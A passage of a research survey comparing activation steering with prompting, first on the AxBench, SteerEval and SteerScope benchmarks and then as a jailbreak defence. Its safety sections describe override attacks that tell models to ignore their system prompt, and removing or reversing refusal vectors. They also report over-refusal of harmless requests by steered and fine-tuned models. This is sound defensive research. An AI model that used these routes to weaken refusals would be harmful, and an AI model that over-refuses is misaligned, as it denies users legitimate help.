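| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 69.2 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

Steering appears to beat prompting on two of the four models, but no single version of steering did so on more than one. The test is somewhat unfair to steering, because five of the twelve instruction types include a detail, such as the number of sections, that one fixed edit cannot convey. Without those five, the all-layer PSR trained on example answers beat prompting on three models.

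Prompting and steering together did much better than either alone. Adding PSR to prompting raised accuracy by 7 to 24 percentage points and lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points. A developer with access to a model's activations can therefore use both, at least for rules of this kind.

### What AxBench leaves out

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that AxBench takes its concepts from SAE labels instead of defining behaviours, does not sort them by how specific they are, and tests them on general requests unrelated to the concept. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. For sentiment, the broadest level might ask for enthusiasm, the middle level for celebratory emphasis, and the most specific level for the word "hooray". SteerEval scores answers as AxBench does, but on a scale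 from 0 to 4.

On Gemma-2-9B, prompting averaged 3.10 without examples and 3.12 with three examples in the prompt, compared with 2.56 for RePS and 1.98 for DiffMean. Averaging the paper's detailed scores by level shows where steering falls behind:

| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Broad goal | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
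| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |

Even DiffMean, which did badly on AxBench, matched prompting on broad goals, but it almost never produced a required word or phrase. Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain prompting's lead on AxBench, where many concepts are narrow. On broad goals, RePS also roughly matched prompting without examples for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but adding three examples to the prompt put prompting ahead on both models. SteerEval did not include A-PSR or FLAS.

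The other gap is side effects, since AxBench checks only whether a steered answer is fluent and on topic. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerScope, which also tests whether the steered model can still answer exam questions, solve maths problems and follow formatting rules, and whether its truthfulness, social bias and refusals change. The paper compares 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and 9B, with prompting run under the same conditions as the rest.

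The next table shows some results for the 2B model. The first three columns give changes in AxBench's ratings, which each run from 0 to 2, for requests in English. The last column gives the share of the combined score's improvement that remained when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
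| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 57% |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

RePS conveyed the concept about as well as prompting but lost more than four times as much relevance. LoRA did better than FLAS, RePS and HyperSteer in every column, so fine-tuning remains highly competitive here. FLAS was at a disadvantage because Yang and colleagues trained it on 500 concepts, while Jin and colleagues had used about 16,000. A-PSR conveyed the concept most strongly. It also lost relevance, which is consistent with Heyman and Vandeputte's results on the 2B model.

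Yang and colleagues then averaged eleven kinds of side effect. At its best setting, A-PSR worsened them by an average of 11% of their range on the 2B model and 12% on the 9B model. On both models, any steering method that conveyed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on average. This held for over 99.8% of a million random weightings of the eleven measures. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, it held for 89% of weightings on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model.

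A prompt has a fixed strength, and A-PSR can exceed it, so a developer who needs a very strong effect may still choose steering despite the extra damage. When a prompt's effect is strong enough, these results give little reason to prefer steering.

### Is steering cheaper?

Advocates of steering often say it takes little computation. Zhengxuan Wu, AxBench's lead author, checked this claim for a 7-billion-parameter model in a July 2025 blog post, *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025). Based on the figures in its tables, a 400-token steering prompt adds 1.56% to the computation for each new token in a 512-token context, 0.24% at 4,096 tokens and 0.06% at 16,384. A steering vector adds about 0.0002% at any length. At 4,096 tokens, the vector adds less than a thousandth as much computation as the prompt, but replacing the prompt with it saves only about a quarter of a percent of the total.

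These figures are rough, and Wu probably underestimates how much compute a prompt adds. The calculation assumes that attention, the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens, handles 64 numbers at a time. That covers only one attention head, and models of this size have dozens. Even at ten times the estimate, the prompt would add only 2.4% at 4,096 tokens.

The more elaborate steering methods can take more time than they save. Jin and colleagues measured no meaningful slowdown from DiffMean or SAE steering, but FLAS took 52% longer per generated token on the 2B model and 39% longer on the 9B model. HyperSteer more than tripled the time needed to process the request but did not slow down generation of the answer. The comparison did not include A-PSR, which should need much less computation than FLAS or HyperSteer because it adds only two directions and one number per layer.

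Prompting also takes less preparation when there are many concepts. In AxBench, each concept's prompt is generated with one call to another language model, while RePS and A-PSR need examples and a training run for each concept. HyperSteer and FLAS avoid the separate runs, but they need one large training run for each model they steer.

### Larger and newer models

Gemma-3-27B, tested in the RePS study, is the largest model in any of these comparisons. A-PSR and FLAS have been compared with prompting on AxBench only on Gemma-2 models. From the 2B to the 9B model, A-PSR's lead over prompting falls from 0.140 to 0.045, and FLAS's from 0.253 to 0.022. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the leads could disappear on models with 27 billion parameters or more.

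FLAS scored 0.960 for new concepts on Qwen3-4B, the newest model. Jin and colleagues compared that with prompting's score on Gemma-2-2B, an older model half the size, and did not test prompting on Qwen3-4B.

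## What do these results mean for steering as a safety measure?

AxBench measures how well a method adds a harmless concept when no user is trying to resist it. A safety measure has to stop a behaviour, leave ordinary requests alone, and work against users who try to get around it, so prompting's win in AxBench may not carry over. A safety prompt and an attacker's message both reach the model as text, and the model may follow either one. A steering vector changes the activations whatever the text says, so a user cannot cancel it by telling the model to ignore it. The user can still search for wording that produces harmful answers despite the vector.

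### Suppression when the user resists

The RePS study comes closest to connecting the two settings. Wu and colleagues reversed the AxBench task, so that the user asks for a concept and the model should leave it out. To suppress the concept, they either forbade it in a system prompt, the developer's standing instruction to the model, or applied a RePS vector with a negative steering factor. The suppression score works like AxBench's score, except that it uses 2 minus the concept rating.

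Without an attack, prompting suppressed concepts better than the steering vector on all four Gemma models. On the 27B model, prompting scored 1.258 and the vector scored 1.031.

For the attack test, Wu and colleagues switched to 20 rules, such as not using emojis or not writing in capitals. Users told the model to ignore its system prompt. On the 27B model, a prompt placed before the request scored 0.275, and the steering vector scored 0.734. Prompting had scored 1.258 on the earlier test, but the drop overstates how much the attack weakened it, because the two tests use different concepts. The next table compares scores on the same 20 rules.

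| Model and layer | Prompt, no attack | Prompt, attack | Vector, no attack | Vector, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.924 | 0.561 | 1.124 | 0.952 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.924 | 0.561 | 0.960 | 0.518 |
| 12B | 0.769 | 0.427 | 1.104 | 0.870 |
| 27B | 0.774 | 0.275 | 0.960 | 0.734 |

The vector already scored higher than the prompt on these rules before the attack. The attack also lowered its score less on the 27B model, by 24% compared with 64% for the prompt. Placing the prompt after the request raised the prompt's score on the 27B model to 0.815 without an attack, but that version scored only 0.135 under attack.

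The prompt did worse under attack as the models got larger. Wu and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions also follow the attacker's more readily. If they are right, the ability that helps prompting in AxBench also makes it less effective against a hostile user.

The vector's advantage depends on the layer. Under attack, the prompt still outperformed the vector at layer 31 of the 9B model and layer 20 of the 2B model. Wu and colleagues also tried many-shot attacks, which use very long prompts, on the 12B model. The vector clearly beat a prompt placed before the request but only roughly matched one placed after it. Placing the prompt after the request had a drawback, though, because models sometimes repeated the prompt to the user.

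Formatting rules are also a poor stand-in for harmful requests, and the vector did not enforce all of them equally well. On the 12B model it worked well against emojis and particular languages but less well against the passive voice and the past tense. In one example, the steered model wrote in ordinary lower case while saying it was "using all capital letters". The test also favoured steering in one way, because telling a model to ignore its instructions is an attack on prompts, and nobody adapted the attack to the vector.

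### Refusing only harmful requests

More direct safety tests steer the model toward refusing. The usual refusal vector is a DiffMean vector that contrasts requests the model refuses with requests it answers. DiffMean did badly in AxBench, but when Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added such a vector on every request in *AlphaSteer*, three models refused at least 99% of jailbreak attempts. BiPO vectors, which also scored poorly on AxBench's concepts, blocked jailbreaks very well in *FineSteer*'s tests (2026). We can therefore infer little from a low AxBench score about whether a method can induce refusal, probably because refusal is a broad behaviour that the model already learned in safety training.

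It is hard to steer a model to refuse harmful requests without making it refuse harmless ones too. With the refusal vector always on, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 4% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. BiPO vectors also made models reject ordinary requests.

AlphaSteer addresses this by making the edit depend on the activation:

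h′ = h + λ · Δ · h

Here λ is the steering factor and Δ is a matrix. Sheng and colleagues want Δ · h to be close to zero for a harmless request and close to the refusal vector r for a malicious one. They first collect activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and find the directions along which these activations are smallest, keeping about 60% of all directions. They restrict Δ to the part of each activation that lies along these directions, which is close to zero for a typical harmless prompt. Then they use linear regression on 2,000 malicious prompts to fit Δ so that Δ · h is close to r.

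The table shows two percentages for each model. The first is the share of jailbreak attempts the model refused, averaged over seven kinds of attack. The second is a usefulness score, which averages compliance on XSTest, quality on everyday requests and accuracy on two sets of maths problems.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 / 67 | 21 / 78 | 25 / 64 |
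| Refusal vector, always on | 100 / 29 | 100 / 20 | 99 / 2 |
| CAST | 81 / 30 | 67 / 30 | 73 / 25 |
| Circuit Breakers | 84 / 44 | 87 / 34 | 70 / 58 |
| AlphaSteer | 92 / 67 | 97 / 76 | 98 / 62 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the models' usefulness and defended them better than Circuit Breakers, a method that uses LoRA to disrupt a model's internal representations of harmful content. On Llama, ordinary refusal training with the same amount of data stopped 69% of the attacks and lowered usefulness to 57. Sheng and colleagues did not test a safety prompt, so their results support steering over two kinds of fine-tuning but don't show whether it beats prompting.

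The defence worked against kinds of attack that were not in its training data. When an automated attack had full access to the steered Llama model, the model still refused 95.5% of attempts. It refused 79.5% with the always-on vector and 57.5% without steering.

But the results depend heavily on the settings. Against one further attack, Llama refused 84% of attempts at the default steering factor of 0.5 but only 18% at 0.45. Usefulness depends on how well the harmless prompts cover what users will ask. With 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, Llama's usefulness fell from 67 to 53. Sheng and colleagues tested no models with more than 9 billion parameters and none that reason at length before answering.

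### Detection as a trigger

Another way to spare harmless requests is to switch steering on only when a detector finds something harmful. Conditional activation steering (CAST) does this by comparing the activation with a learned direction. Sheng and colleagues tested CAST on three models, and all three scored zero on both sets of maths problems. They traced Llama's failure to the trigger, which misclassified maths questions as harmful and turned on the refusal vector.

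AxBench is somewhat encouraging because simple directions such as DiffMean detected concepts well even when they steered badly. Wu and colleagues also found that ordinarily trained vectors detected concepts better than RePS vectors did, so a developer could use one vector to detect a harmful request and another to steer the model's response.

Detecting when to steer for safety is harder than AxBench's detection task, however, because attackers disguise harmful requests and most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will turn on steering for 95 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones. Unless false alarms are much rarer than this, steering has to do little damage to normal answers.

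A developer with a good detector could also block the answer. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing detectors that use activations mostly do this, and do not guide the model toward a safe alternative. Its method combines detection with steering. It trains a classifier b(h) that should be positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. The method checks b(h) at every token, and when the value is negative, it calculates the smallest change to the activations that satisfies a condition for moving them back toward the safe side. The paper reports large reductions in successful attacks across four model families. Its mathematical guarantees hold only if the classifier has learned the right boundary, which is the same weakness that made CAST fail.

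### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering under the same attacks

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) tested steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same four models, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters. The prompting method was Self-reminder, which adds instructions to behave safely. The fine-tuning methods were Circuit Breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to stay safe while its activations are adversarially altered.

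Their steering method, CC-Delta, compares the SAE features active on the words of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak. It keeps the features that shift consistently and adds their average shift back to undo the jailbreak's effect. Once the settings are fixed, the edit is just adding one vector, so the SAE is needed only to find that vector.

All the defences made the models safer. LAT reached higher peak safety than CC-Delta on three of the four models. On Llama-3.1-8B the two were about equally safe, but CC-Delta preserved much more of the model's usefulness. The comparison is uneven because LAT had about twice as much training data. CC-Delta also has a practical advantage, since developers can adjust its strength after training.

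Assogba and colleagues claim the best balance of safety and usefulness only among methods with adjustable strength, all of which are steering methods, so their claim does not show that steering beats a safety prompt. *Self-Guard* (2026) offers some evidence that it can, since its safety vector made reasoning models more likely to refuse attacks than the Self-reminder prompt did. But a method that makes refusal more likely is not necessarily a better defence overall, as the always-on refusal vector shows.

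CC-Delta also bears on the dispute over SAEs. It clearly outperformed a mean-difference vector on all four models, including against attacks it had not trained on. Good protection often took tens to hundreds of features, whereas AxBench steered with one feature chosen by its label. The main drawback was that the models became worse at following instructions, with IFEval scores falling roughly in proportion as safety rose. This suggests that resisting jailbreaks and following instructions are partly in conflict, which fits Wu and colleagues' explanation for the weakness of prompts.

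Fine-tuning can similarly make a model harder to jailbreak but more likely to refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested three ways of training Gemma-2-9B to refuse harmful requests. Preference training cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 59.1% to 3.4%, but refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 0.4% to 31.6%. Training on written reasoning about safety kept refusals of harmless requests at 0.8%, but 38.6% of the jailbreaks still succeeded. Over-refusal is therefore a poor general reason to prefer fine-tuning to steering.

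### When harmless steering weakens refusals

Steering meant for another purpose can also make a model less safe. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B to refuse fewer harmless requests or to write in JSON, a structured data format. Both kinds of steering worked; compliance steering, for example, cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%. But both also made jailbreaks more successful, with success rates of nearly 99% in some cases. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the steering vectors making the model more likely to comply in the first few words of its answer, since it tends to continue as it began.

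Steering can either increase or decrease how often a model complies with harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters toward traits such as sycophancy and openness. Depending on the trait, the success rate of harmful requests rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. The change was usually under 15 points without a jailbreak but often over 30 with a simple one. Within the Qwen family, larger models changed more.

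Li and colleagues found that the direction of a vector mattered more than the apparent meaning of the trait. Vectors that pointed away from the model's refusal direction made attacks easier, and vectors that pointed toward it made them harder. Under one attack, this alignment explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models, though almost none in the smallest. Removing the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction consistently reduced the side effect:

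v′ = v − (v · r) · r

Here v is the steering vector and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. A developer can make this correction before using a vector, but should still test the steered model against jailbreaks. Fine-tuned models should get the same test, since earlier work cited by Xiong and colleagues found that training on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

### Who can use steering

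Anyone who can send text to a model can try a safety prompt, but steering requires access to the model's activations. In practice, that access is limited to the company that runs the model or, if the weights are openly available, anyone who runs their own copy. A business that uses a hosted model through a text interface can add its own steering vector only if the provider offers that option.

This restriction also protects the defence on a hosted model, because users cannot see the vector or switch it off. Steering offers little protection when the weights are open, because people who run their own copy of the model can remove the vector as easily as the developer added it. Sheng and colleagues warn that someone could also reverse the refusal vector to make jailbreaks easier.
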